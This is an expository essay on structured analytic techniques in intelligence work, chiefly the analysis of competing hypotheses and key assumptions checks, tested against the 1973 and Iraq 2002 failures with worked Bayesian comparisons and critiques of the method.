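# Do structured analytic techniques reduce bias? Evidence from intelligence analysis and its bearing on AI developers' risk judgements

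## What structured analytic techniques are and why agencies adopted them

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures for reasoning about an intelligence question. Analysts use them when a government needs a judgement, for example on whether a neighbour is about to attack, but the facts are incomplete, ambiguous or deliberately falsified. The people who devised the techniques, many of them former intelligence officers, wanted to protect analysts from predictable errors of reasoning. Agencies in the United States and Britain widely adopted them after their 2002 estimates of Iraq's weapons proved false, mostly without testing whether the techniques work. Whether they work also matters to AI developers, who have to judge from incomplete evidence how dangerous their own products are and have reasons to hope for a reassuring result.

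The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, the standard American handbook of the techniques, starts from three lasting difficulties of intelligence work: the complexity of world events, incomplete and ambiguous information, and the limits of the human mind. A written procedure can do little about the first two, but it addresses the third by making analysts write down the steps they would otherwise take in their heads, where colleagues can't inspect them.

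The handbook sorts the techniques into three families. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments explicit. In a key assumptions check, analysts list the assumptions under a judgement and ask how well supported each one is and what follows if it is false. Contrarian techniques challenge the prevailing view. The oldest is devil's advocacy, in which one person builds the best case against that view, whatever they privately think. It is a challenge exercise, a procedure that assigns people to argue against the prevailing view or to imagine its failure. Imaginative techniques look for possibilities nobody has yet considered. In alternative futures analysis, a group picks the two most important and uncertain forces in a situation, chooses two opposite outcomes for each, and writes a scenario for each of the four combinations.

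Most of the research concerns a diagnostic technique called the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst uses a table to rate how consistent each item of evidence is with each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

### Biases, and what counts as a better judgement

The techniques' designers were most often concerned with confirmation bias, which means seeking, interpreting or weighting evidence in favour of a belief already held. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst, manager and teacher for half a century, gave an example in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. On 6 October 1973 CIA analysts told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that war between Israel and its neighbours Egypt and Syria was unlikely, hours after he had learned that it had begun. The analysts had seen both Arab armies mobilise, but they believed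 that Egypt would not fight before it had rebuilt its air force, so they took the movements for exercises or for defence against an Israeli attack. Egypt's government had encouraged that belief. Ten years later a supervisor explained that his team had kept waiting for one more sign before raising the alarm, until the war was under way.

Davis conceded that anecdotes are no substitute for controlled experiments. This one also has another possible explanation, since a team may weigh the evidence fairly and still set too high a bar for raising an alarm.

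The 1973 evidence was also weakly diagnostic, meaning that it was not much more probable under one hypothesis than under another. The National Research Council, in *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), pointed out that a government may recall its diplomats or put its forces on alert because it intends to attack or because it hopes to prevent an attack. An analyst who expects peace can easily interpret reports of either action as consistent with peace.

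An order effect is a change in judgement caused only by the order in which evidence arrives. For example, two analysts may reach different probabilities from the same reports because one read the alarming report first and the other read it last. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent reports should not matter. An analyst starts with the odds of a hypothesis before the evidence and multiplies them by a factor for each report. The factor is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Starting odds of 1 to 4, with factors of 3 and one half, give odds of 3 to 8, or a probability of about 27%, whichever report the analyst reads first.

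Researchers use three standards to assess the quality of a judgement, which is a separate question from whether it is free of such biases. Two of these are coherence and calibration. Coherence means that a person's probabilities are consistent with one another. An analyst who gives an attack 50%, a bluff 40% and an exercise 30%, when exactly one of them must be true, is incoherent because the probabilities add up to 120%. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated analyst gives many events an 80% chance, about eight in ten of them occur. A single estimate is therefore not enough to measure calibration.

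Accuracy is closeness to the truth. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. Suppose 30% of border incidents of some kind lead to fighting. This is the base rate, meaning how common something is before anyone considers the evidence of the particular case. An analyst who answers 30% every time is coherent and perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.21 and can't help anyone tell which incidents to worry about. A colleague who gives 90% to every incident that escalates and 10% to every other incident is underconfident, so his calibration is imperfect, but he is more accurate, with a score of 0.01.

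Removing a bias doesn't necessarily make a judgement more accurate. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 80%. An analyst's attachment to the hypothesis raises his estimate by ten percentage points and his habitual caution lowers it by ten, so he reports 80%. If a procedure corrects only for the attachment, he will report 70%. A procedure may also introduce new errors, for instance by leading analysts to discard useful evidence. And an unbiased analyst can still be wrong if he relies on a source who lies. Showing that a technique reduces confirmation bias is therefore not enough to show that it improves analysts' conclusions.

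### Richards Heuer and the CIA

The psychology of bias reached the CIA mainly through Richards Heuer. He had studied philosophy, joined the agency in 1951 and spent 24 years in its clandestine branch before moving to the analytic side in 1975. Davis, who wrote the introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), traces Heuer's interest in method to two experiences: the controversial case of the Soviet defector Yuriy Nosenko, and a master's degree that introduced him to new methods in social science. Between 1978 and 1986 Heuer wrote a series of articles explaining the findings of cognitive psychology to CIA analysts in language they could use. The agency's Center for the Study of Intelligence published revised and extended versions of them as the 1999 book.

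Heuer argued that the world is too complicated to take in directly, so people build a simplified mental model of it and interpret new information through that model. In his view, analysts need these models to finish their work on time, and the models work well enough while events continue as before. But when events change course, the analysts who know the most have the most to unlearn. He recalled that some of the CIA's German specialists accepted that East and West Germany were moving towards reunification only after less specialised supervisors prodded them.

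More information does not solve the problem, because analysts fit it into the model they already have. Warning them about bias does not solve it either. Davis relays a comparison with optical illusions, which viewers still see even when the picture is labelled as an illusion. Heuer therefore reasoned that analysts need procedures that force them to set out their assumptions and take rival explanations seriously.

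The experiments Heuer drew on showed that people have these biases, but none tested the procedure he proposed as a remedy. He nonetheless called his eight-step method a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in the book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

Heuer's ideas entered CIA training well before his book appeared. Robert Gates, who ran the analytic directorate from 1982 to 1986, reviewed almost every assessment and sent many back because they were poorly argued. The trainers who set up new courses for him drew partly on Heuer's articles. Douglas MacEachin, who held the same post from 1993 to 1996, read papers the directorate had already published. By his account, roughly a third of those meant to assist policymakers contained no discernible argument for their judgements, and another third had poor arguments. He ordered a course, Tradecraft 2000, that taught analysts to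 state the assumptions their forecasts depended on. Nearly all the directorate's analysts and managers attended it in 1996 and 1997, presumably including many of those who worked on Iraq five years later.

### The estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons programmes. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. After the invasion of March 2003, American-led inspectors searched the country and found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme.

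The agencies relied heavily on one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named Curveball, for the claim that Iraq made biological agents in mobile laboratories. German officers questioned him and passed on what he said, but the American analysts who used the reports had not questioned him themselves. Some officials' doubts about him did not reach the people who most needed to hear them. In 2011 he publicly admitted that he had made the story up. Analysts cannot expose such an informant by weighing reports against hypotheses, however fairly they do it, so someone also has to check the source.

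Three inquiries followed, and they blamed somewhat different things. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which reported in July 2004, found that most of the estimate's major judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. It blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active programmes, which it called groupthink, and criticised the agencies for not using the devil's advocates and red teams they had for testing such presumptions. This finding contributed the most to the case for structured techniques. In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler reported the same month and put more weight on poor checking of human sources and on worst-case estimates that lost their caveats and became accepted wisdom.

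The WMD Commission, an American presidential inquiry, reported in 2005. It faulted intelligence collection and the handling of the informant Curveball, but was especially critical of the analysts. In a passage quoted by RAND, a policy research institute, it described them as "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". RAND adds that the reliability of the sources and gaps in US collection were also at issue.

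Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the Iraq case in detail, thought the inquiries had overstated the difference that better reasoning would have made. He criticised analysts for treating the absence of evidence as a sign of successful concealment and for not asking what they would expect to see if Iraq had disarmed. But he argued that analysts who avoided these mistakes would have been less certain, and still would not have concluded that Iraq had no weapons. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before, had hidden programmes from inspectors, and had put up with years of ruinous sanctions when full cooperation might have ended them. At the time, it was more plausible that he had something to hide than that he had disarmed.

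Jervis's argument is hard to answer, and it limits what anyone should expect from a technique. The best realistic result in 2002 was a move from "Iraq has these weapons" to "Iraq probably has them". That would have improved calibration, though policymakers might not have acted differently. One piece of Heuer's advice might even have made matters worse. He warned analysts not to dismiss possible deception merely because they saw no sign of it, since a good deception leaves few signs. The advice is sound in general, but in 2002 it would have helped to sustain the wrong hypothesis.

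### From the 2004 Act to the handbooks

In December 2004, with the attacks of 11 September 2001 as much in mind as Iraq, Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. Section 1017 gave the director 180 days to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct, "as appropriate", "alternative analysis" of their information and conclusions, which Congress noted was commonly called "red-team analysis". Section 1019 required regular reviews of finished reports, in which reviewers should consider, among other things, whether analysts had separated the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions.

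Neither section names a structured technique, so the Act did not make the techniques compulsory, although writers on intelligence often say it did. An agency could arguably comply by asking a second group of experts for an independent opinion.

The director's office, ODNI, turned the law into standards in 2007 and replaced them in January 2015 with *Analytic Standards*, or Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to ODNI's page *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved them again in June 2023. Under the directive, analysts must use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". They should assess plausible alternative hypotheses, state the assumptions their argument depends on, and explain what follows if those assumptions prove wrong. The last two steps make up most of a key assumptions check, though the directive doesn't use that name. ODNI also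 defines "likely" as 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%, and a reviewer with enough past reports could use those ranges to check calibration.

But ODNI prescribes no particular technique. Experts at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) also said that the directive sets out what characteristics analysis should have but leaves open how to conduct it.

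The techniques spread through handbooks and courses. The Defense Intelligence Agency built its introductory courses for analysts on a set of basic techniques and described them in *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the handbook already in use at the CIA's school for analysts. In the 2009 edition of that handbook, the edition most later writers cite, the CIA claimed that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for absorbing and evaluating large amounts of data, but cited no evidence. Britain's Ministry of Defence included ACH in its own handbook in 2013. Dhami et al. (2019) call the method's popularity surprising, given how little research had tested whether it is useful.

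The agencies had other reasons to like the techniques. A completed table records how a team reached its view and gives colleagues specific points to dispute. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, such methods also raise decision-makers' confidence in the conclusions. They can do so even when the conclusions are wrong, so a technique that fails to improve accuracy may leave its readers worse off. The National Research Council, whose committee heard several presentations in favour of wider use, asked the agencies to begin judging every method by its plausibility in light of basic science and by its performance under conditions as close as possible to analysts' working conditions.

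## Carrying out an analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysts who favour one explanation usually find plenty of evidence for it, and often don't notice that most of this evidence would fit other explanations too. Heuer designed ACH to make them compare every explanation with every item of evidence. ACH uses a table because few people can do this in their heads. *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis* (Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, 2006) cites research which found that people have difficulty handling four variables at once and find five nearly impossible.

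Suppose a government has found a chemical plant in a hostile country and wants to know whether it makes nerve agents (hypothesis A) or fertiliser (hypothesis B).

### The eight steps

In step 1 the analyst lists the hypotheses, ideally with colleagues who see the problem differently, and doesn't judge any until the list is finished. Heuer recommends a group because experiments show that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and an analyst can't choose the right answer if nobody has thought of it. There is no correct number of hypotheses. Heuer advises listing more when the uncertainty or the stakes are higher, but he thought that more than seven might be unmanageable and suggested merging some in that case. The analyst also decides how to word the hypotheses and how finely to divide them. At the chemical works, someone might add the hypothesis that the site makes both products,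 or that its owners have abandoned it. The example here keeps to two hypotheses so that the arithmetic is easier to follow.

Heuer warned against rejecting deception just because no evidence supports it yet, and the same applies to any hypothesis at this step. In 1998 American agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, but India then tested them. Heuer argued that an analyst using ACH would certainly have listed a test with concealed preparations as a hypothesis. That is easy to say in hindsight, because a hypothesis is listed only if someone thinks of it.

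In step 2, the analyst lists evidence and arguments. Heuer uses "evidence" very broadly, to include the analyst's own assumptions about a foreign leader's goals and things that are missing. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what they should expect to see, or not see, if it were true. If the works makes fertiliser, for example, somebody should have seen fertiliser leaving it. Heuer gives no rule for what counts as a single item, so the analyst has to decide, and the decision can change the result.

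In step 3 the analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst then works across the rows, comparing each item with every hypothesis before starting the next. The purpose is to find the diagnostic items, which are more likely under some hypotheses than others. Heuer illustrates this with invented evidence on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein fits every hypothesis, because he might announce one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate. The analyst can mark the table with pluses and minuses or letters, and can add a scale for how important each item is or how easily an adversary could have faked it.

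In step 4, the analyst revises the table by rewording hypotheses, adding missing ones, and merging any that the evidence doesn't distinguish. The analyst also deletes items of evidence with no diagnostic value and keeps a separate list of them. Heuer doesn't say how little diagnostic value an item must have to be deleted.

The analyst waits until step 5 to read down the columns and judge each hypothesis as a whole, trying to disprove it. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. In step 6 the analyst picks out the few items of evidence that decide the result and asks what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or planted. The analyst may need to go back to the original source of a report, or imagine how a foreign deception planner would see the problem.

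In step 7, the analyst writes a report, which should give the likelihood of every hypothesis and explain why the analyst rejected the alternatives. Heuer notes that "probably true" could mean anything from 55 to 85%, but he lets the analyst decide whether to give a number. He also admits that many analysts dislike discussing alternatives, because it makes a report longer and less persuasive and a reader may seize on one that they rejected. In step 8, the analyst lists future observations that would change the judgement, such as a trainload of fertiliser leaving the works. Writing these down beforehand makes them harder to explain away if they occur.

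Heuer thought that once analysts had practised the procedure, they could absorb its basic ideas into their ordinary thinking and save the full version for highly controversial issues.

### The scoring rule

Heuer's 1999 text contains no numerical scale. In later training material, analysts rate each item from +2 (highly consistent with the hypothesis) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to −2 (highly inconsistent). They then add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis, and the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero ranks first.

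An analyst might fill in the table for the chemical works as follows. The last two columns, which are not part of ACH, convert each rating into the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis is true. A rating of +2 becomes 0.9, +1 becomes 0.7, 0 becomes 0.5, −1 becomes 0.3 and −2 becomes 0.1.

| Item of evidence | Rating for A (weapons) | Rating for B (fertiliser) | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true |
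|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Soldiers guard the gate | +2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2. Lorries arrive only at night | +2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3. The works buys large amounts of phosphorus compounds | +2 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4. The defence ministry pays some of the chemists | +2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5. The buildings give off almost no heat all winter | −2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | | |

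The analyst expects a weapons plant to run all winter, so the cold buildings count heavily against A. They count only mildly against B, because although most fertiliser plants stay open in winter, some close while farmers aren't buying. B scores −1 and A scores −2, so B ranks first, even though each of the other four items fits A better. The ranking depends entirely on item 5, because both hypotheses would score zero without it.

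Heuer gave so little weight to support because anyone can compile a long list of facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, while hard evidence against one is difficult to find. The rule also loses no information when an item that supports one hypothesis counts equally strongly against its rival. If an inspector found a shell filled with nerve agent at the works, the analyst would rate it +2 for A and −2 for B, and the −2 would count. The rule loses information when an item fits one hypothesis well and is neutral for the other, as with items 1, 2 and 4.

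### The same case under Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem uses all the ratings. If the items are independent of one another once we know what the site is, the analyst multiplies the probabilities in each column:

A: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.06561

B: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.02625

If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is its share of the total:

0.06561 ÷ (0.06561 + 0.02625) = 0.714, or about 71%.

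So the same ratings favour fertiliser under the ACH rule and weapons under Bayes' theorem. The cold buildings are three times as probable under B (fertiliser) as under A (weapons). The other four items together are about 7.5 times as probable under A as under B, but the ACH rule does not count them.

Now suppose that, among sites of this kind, fertiliser plants are four times as common as weapons plants. The prior probabilities are then 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B:

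(0.2 × 0.06561) ÷ (0.2 × 0.06561 + 0.8 × 0.02625) = 0.385.

A falls to about 38%, and B is again the better guess. But the ACH totals match this answer only by luck. If weapons plants had been four times as common, the probability of A would be 91%, and the totals would still be −2 and −1. None of the eight steps includes a base rate. An analyst could enter it as a row of the table, which Heuer's broad definition of evidence allows, but that row could lower a total by at most 2, however extreme the base rate was.

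The calculation also assumed independent items. Suppose instead that the first four all go back to one defector, whose single report reached the analyst through four foreign services, each passing on a different detail. The analyst has one report and should count it once. Using only the ratings for item 1, along with the cold buildings, gives

A: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

B: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

With equal priors, B now leads with a probability of 0.15 ÷ 0.24, or about 62%. Anyone who multiplies probabilities without checking where the reports came from will be badly overconfident in A. The ACH rule avoids this error here only because it ignores positive ratings. If the defector's four details had counted against A, the analyst would have subtracted all four.

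B is more likely in two of these three calculations, so the ACH ranking is sometimes right. But the ACH totals are the same in all three, even though which hypothesis is more likely depends on the base rate and the origin of the reports.

### Objections to the method

Much of the criticism concerns the word "consistent", which Heuer never defines. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, point out that an analyst may take it to mean either the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis or the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which can be very different. In an example they borrow from Frank Stech and Christopher Elsaesser of the MITRE Corporation, an analyst learns that someone has detected krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. Uranium enrichment, in the example, releases krypton, so the analyst concludes that the country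 probably has an enrichment programme. But oil companies also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines, so the gas is quite likely to turn up in an oil-producing country anyway. The analyst will notice this if they ask how probable krypton would be without a programme, but may miss it if they ask how probable a programme is given krypton.

Pope and Jøsang say that Heuer makes no claim about which probability to use. That is slightly unfair, because in step 3 he suggests asking how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. But he presents this only as an optional refinement, and a reader can't tell from a table of pluses and minuses whether the analyst asked the question.

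Even analysts who agree on the question may mean different things by the same rating. If −2 means a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and every other number in the example stays the same, the probability of A drops from 71% to 20%. The ACH rule is easiest to justify when "highly inconsistent" means nearly impossible, because one such item should then outweigh several moderately supportive ones. But a reader cannot tell from the rating alone which probability the analyst meant.

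A related problem is the emphasis on disproof, which Heuer took from scientific method and which is close to the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsification. Popper observed that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. But his argument applies to universal statements, and "This site makes weapons" is a claim about one place. Cold buildings make it less probable but don't refute it, since the plant may be finished but not yet running. Evidence for and against such a claim differs only in whether it raises or lowers the claim's probability, so there is no logical reason to count one and ignore the other.

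Pope and colleagues add that analysts, unlike scientists, often study people who try to deceive them, so the most likely hypothesis may be the one with the most evidence against it. They also object to deleting weak evidence in step 4. An adversary who plans a deception will fake or hide the strongest indicators, so the minor items an analyst deletes may be the ones that would have exposed it. Weak items can also add up. Item 3 might be deleted because it fits both hypotheses, but deleting it lowers the probability of A from 71% to 66%. Ten independent items of the same strength would turn even odds into odds of about 12 to 1.

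In a 2018 critique, the philosopher Nicholaos Jones judged ACH at least as good as its rivals in several ways, including ease of use. His main objection is that its rankings are unstable when every hypothesis has some evidence against it. If "inconsistent" means logically contradictory, the table gives no way to rank hypotheses that have all failed. If it means something looser, the ranking can depend on how the analyst divides the evidence into items.

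The chemical works example shows how this can happen. If the analyst adds a sixth item, that nobody has seen fertiliser leave the site, and rates it 0 for A and −1 for B, both hypotheses score −2. If the analyst instead splits that item into two rows, one for rail shipments and one for road shipments, B scores −3 and A ranks first, although nobody has learned anything new. Jones thinks Heuer's advice to concentrate on diagnostic evidence doesn't help, because it doesn't explain how to divide evidence into items. Bayes' theorem avoids the problem in principle, since the probability of seeing neither kind of shipment is the same however many rows the evidence takes up, but an analyst who treats the two rows as independent will make the same mistake.

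Tim van Gelder, a philosopher who has developed ways of diagramming arguments, criticises the table itself. An analyst with seven hypotheses and thirty items of evidence has to make 210 ratings, most of which do little to identify the best hypothesis, and he thinks people get lost in that many. He also argues that whether an item is consistent with a hypothesis depends on other assumptions. Cold buildings are evidence against a weapons plant only if such a plant would run in winter, and the table has no place for that assumption or the arguments for and against it. The table also can't show that some hypotheses are versions of others, such as two kinds of fertiliser plant.

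### What defenders reply

Defenders of ACH say these critics treat an aid to thinking as if it were a calculation. They see its purpose as widening the set of hypotheses, ranking them roughly and leaving an audit trail. Heuer's text largely supports them. He calls the count of minuses "only a rough ranking", because some evidence matters more than other evidence, and tells the reader, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He values the procedure because it makes analysts spend time on explanations they would otherwise neglect, and he reports that they commonly end up less sure of what they thought they knew.

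The audit trail is useful even when the ranking is wrong. A colleague who reads the table for the chemical works can see that the ranking depends on the cold buildings, and can ask an engineer whether a nerve-agent plant would run all winter. A conventional essay might have left that dependence unclear.

But Heuer also wrote that the procedure increases the odds of getting the right answer, a claim about accuracy that experiments have mostly failed to support. His advice to analysts who disagree with the table weakens the defence further. He says they must have left out something that influences their thinking, and should add it so that the table reflects their best judgement. That is sensible if they did forget something, but it also lets analysts who are attached to a hypothesis add rows until the table supports it, and the finished record will look just as careful. So if the totals are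 binding, analysts inherit the scoring rule's errors, and if they are not, the table offers less protection against confirmation bias than it seems to.

### Proposed repairs

Most attempts to fix the method replace its ratings with probabilities. *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) converts the table into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which things affect the probability of others. Each hypothesis and each item of evidence becomes a point in the diagram with its own small table of probabilities, and the analyst has to state how likely each hypothesis was before seeing the evidence. Software then calculates how likely each hypothesis is given the evidence, how sensitive that result is to each item, and what new evidence would be most worth collecting.

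In their invented example about terrorists choosing oil targets in Iran, one item of evidence has a probability of 0.7 if the attackers choose a pipeline and 0.01 if they don't. Observing it multiplies the odds of a pipeline attack by 70, but a plus sign doesn't show the size of that effect.

Converting the table does not by itself solve the problem of dependent evidence, because the arrows run only from hypotheses to items. Valtorta and colleagues therefore add points between the hypotheses and the items, which they say matter most when analysts deal with rumours and deception. In the chemical works example, an analyst would add a point for the defector's report and connect items 1 to 4 to it, so that doubts about the defector would weaken all four.

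Someone still has to supply the probabilities. Valtorta and colleagues initially gave every linked item a probability of one divided by the number of items in the table, whether the cell held a plus or a minus. They stress that this is only a starting value, but an analyst in a hurry might well leave it unchanged. They had not tested the method in an operational setting. *BARD* (2020) describes a later technique in which groups build such networks together.

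Pope and Jøsang replace steps 3 to 6 with a calculus called subjective logic. Analysts divide their opinion of a statement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add to 1. This lets them distinguish evenly balanced evidence from scarce evidence. The probability of the statement is the belief plus the uncertainty multiplied by the base rate. For example, an opinion with 0.7 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty, at a base rate of 0.5, gives a probability of 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. The software calculates how diagnostic each item of evidence is, so analysts no longer have to judge that separately.

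With this method, analysts also ask different questions about different kinds of evidence. For a symptom such as krypton, they estimate how probable it would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. For a possible cause, they estimate how probable the hypothesis would be with and without it. Pope and Jøsang use the example of President Kennedy's public warning in 1962 against placing Soviet missiles in Cuba. An analyst who asks how likely the warning would be if missiles were on their way may read it as a sign of missiles, although Kennedy presumably meant it to keep them out.

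Pope and Jøsang's advice on base rates is less convincing. For events that can happen only once, they tell analysts to give every hypothesis the same starting probability and to enter any reason to favour one as evidence. This guards against counting the same reason twice, but it makes the result depend on how the analyst divides the hypotheses. If the analyst splits B into two kinds of fertiliser plant that fit the evidence equally well, A's starting probability drops from one half to one third, and its final probability from 71% to 56%. The mathematics is also unfamiliar to most analysts. *A Critique of Three Decision Support Techniques*, which examines subjective logic among other methods, calls for deeper scrutiny of non-standard mathematics before anyone relies on it for critical or strategic decisions.

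Analysts can adopt the most useful parts of these repairs with only pencil and paper. They can write down a base rate before they start, ask in every cell how probable the item would be if the hypothesis were true, group the rows by original source so that one informant counts once, and keep the weak items. These steps don't make the probabilities correct, but they let a colleague challenge a specific number.

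Argument maps address van Gelder's complaints about the table. In his version, hypothesis mapping, the analyst draws a branching diagram with the question at the top, the hypotheses below it, and the relevant evidence and arguments under each hypothesis. The assumption that a weapons plant would run in winter and the objection that the plant may not have opened yet each get their own box. Van Gelder expects this to make analysts right more often, but a map alone does not show how to combine the arguments into a probability. Johansson (2024), in *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis*, finds it unclear how ACH or Bayesian analysis should fit into such maps.

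*Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) combines the two approaches by treating each inconsistent item as an argument that attacks a hypothesis. Like ACH, this version focuses on conflicts rather than support, so it would also leave out the four items that favour a weapons plant.

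## Carrying out key assumptions checks and challenge exercises, and the evidence for each

In the chemical works example, fertiliser ranked first only because the analyst believed that a weapons plant would run all winter. A key assumptions check makes such beliefs explicit. In a challenge exercise, someone argues or imagines that the prevailing judgement is wrong.

### The key assumptions check

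The US Army's *RT Handbook v6*, a manual for staff who challenge their own side's plans, allows an hour or two for the check and divides it into four steps:

1. Write down the current judgement where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that the judgement needs.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises the judgement can't do without, and note what information or circumstances would undermine each of them.

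Analysts can do this alone or in a group, at the start of a project and again before they settle on a judgement. For each remaining assumption, they ask how confident they are in it and why, whether it was once true but may no longer be, and how the judgement would change if it were false. In a later textbook, Heuer and Randolph Pherson, another former intelligence officer, sort assumptions into solid, correct with some caveats, and unsupported, and treat the unsupported ones as key uncertainties.

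Step 2 is the hardest because people seldom notice what they take for granted. It helps to include someone from outside the team, who is more likely to ask why everyone believes something.

### The check applied to Iraq's weapons

This table applies a key assumptions check to the judgement that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and an active nuclear programme. Its facts come from the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, but the choice of assumptions and the ratings are illustrative.

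| Assumption | Support in 2002 | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Iraq still has the chemical and biological stocks it can't account for | Correct with caveats. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had hidden stocks before. But after 1996 UN inspectors found no conclusive evidence against its claim to have destroyed them. | Gaps in Iraq's records no longer suggest that weapons exist. Analysts need evidence of new production. |
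| 2. Saddam Hussein obstructs inspectors because he has weapons to hide | Correct with caveats. He had deceived inspectors for years. But one source said that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons, because in the Middle East that would be suicidal. | Obstruction is about as likely with weapons as without them, so it is not diagnostic. |
| 3. The informants who describe mobile laboratories are truthful | Unsupported. Virtually all the information came from Curveball, whom some CIA officers doubted. | The claim about mobile laboratories has almost nothing behind it. |
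| 4. The aluminium tubes that Iraq is buying are for enriching uranium | Unsupported. The tubes could work in centrifuges, but they had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. | The nuclear case loses what most agencies called "compelling evidence". Most of the rest is purchases that also have civilian uses. |

Assumption 2 did the most damage, because it led analysts to dismiss evidence against the others. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, and officers took their reports for disinformation. A team that doubted assumption 2 would have had to weigh these reports on their merits.

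The check would also have given the agencies specific evidence to look for. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review the CIA commissioned from former senior officers, describes a long list of intelligence needs that one of the agency's centres issued at about the time of the 2002 estimate. The list described in great detail the gaps in the agencies' knowledge of the weapons programmes, but was based on the assumption that the programmes were continuing. A team that had filled in the right-hand column could have asked collectors to look for people who had helped to destroy the stocks.

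Even so, the check would probably not have reversed the judgement, for the reasons Jervis gave. Many of Iraq's own senior commanders believed that some chemical weapons remained. The WMD Commission thought that more imaginative analysis would probably not have led to the right answer, though it would have warned policymakers of the range of possibilities.

Such a table is also much easier to write when you know the answer. A team in 2002 might have called assumption 2 solid, or never have listed it. In 12 years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons, and the senior intelligence officer for the region told the commission that the idea would have been very hard to publish even as a red-team exercise. When such a team checks its own assumptions, it may well miss the one that matters most.

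Another weakness is that none of the four steps combines the ratings. If a judgement needs four independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41% (0.8⁴). An analyst who marks each one "probably true" can easily miss this. The Iraq assumptions don't fit the formula neatly, because they weren't independent and the nuclear claim, for instance, didn't depend on Curveball. But anyone who uses the technique should at least ask how likely it is that the necessary assumptions are all true.

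Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment that isolates the key assumptions check. In the RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce reported little or no evidence that particular techniques reduce the biases they target. The usual argument for the check is that bad assumptions have caused major failures. Kerr and colleagues, for example, name uncritical acceptance of established assumptions as the most important methodological weakness in the analysis of Iraq. Such failures are a good reason to want a remedy, but they don't show that the key assumptions check works.

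An experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give analysts a file in which one important assumption is false, ask half of them to carry out the check, and compare the probabilities the two groups report. They would also need a second file in which all the assumptions are true, to find out whether the check helps analysts spot false assumptions or just makes them doubt every assumption.

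### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have tested challenge exercises more often than key assumptions checks, but they have measured different things: how many reasons people think of, how confident they are afterwards and, least often, whether their judgements are more accurate. Thinking of more reasons doesn't help if the reasons are bad, and lower confidence is an improvement only in people who were overconfident.

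Suppose that 70% of an organisation's plans succeed and that its planners give every plan a 90% chance. Their average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. An exercise that lowers their estimates to 70% improves the score to 0.21. If it lowers them to 50%, the score is 0.25 again, so the planners have become much less confident without becoming more accurate.

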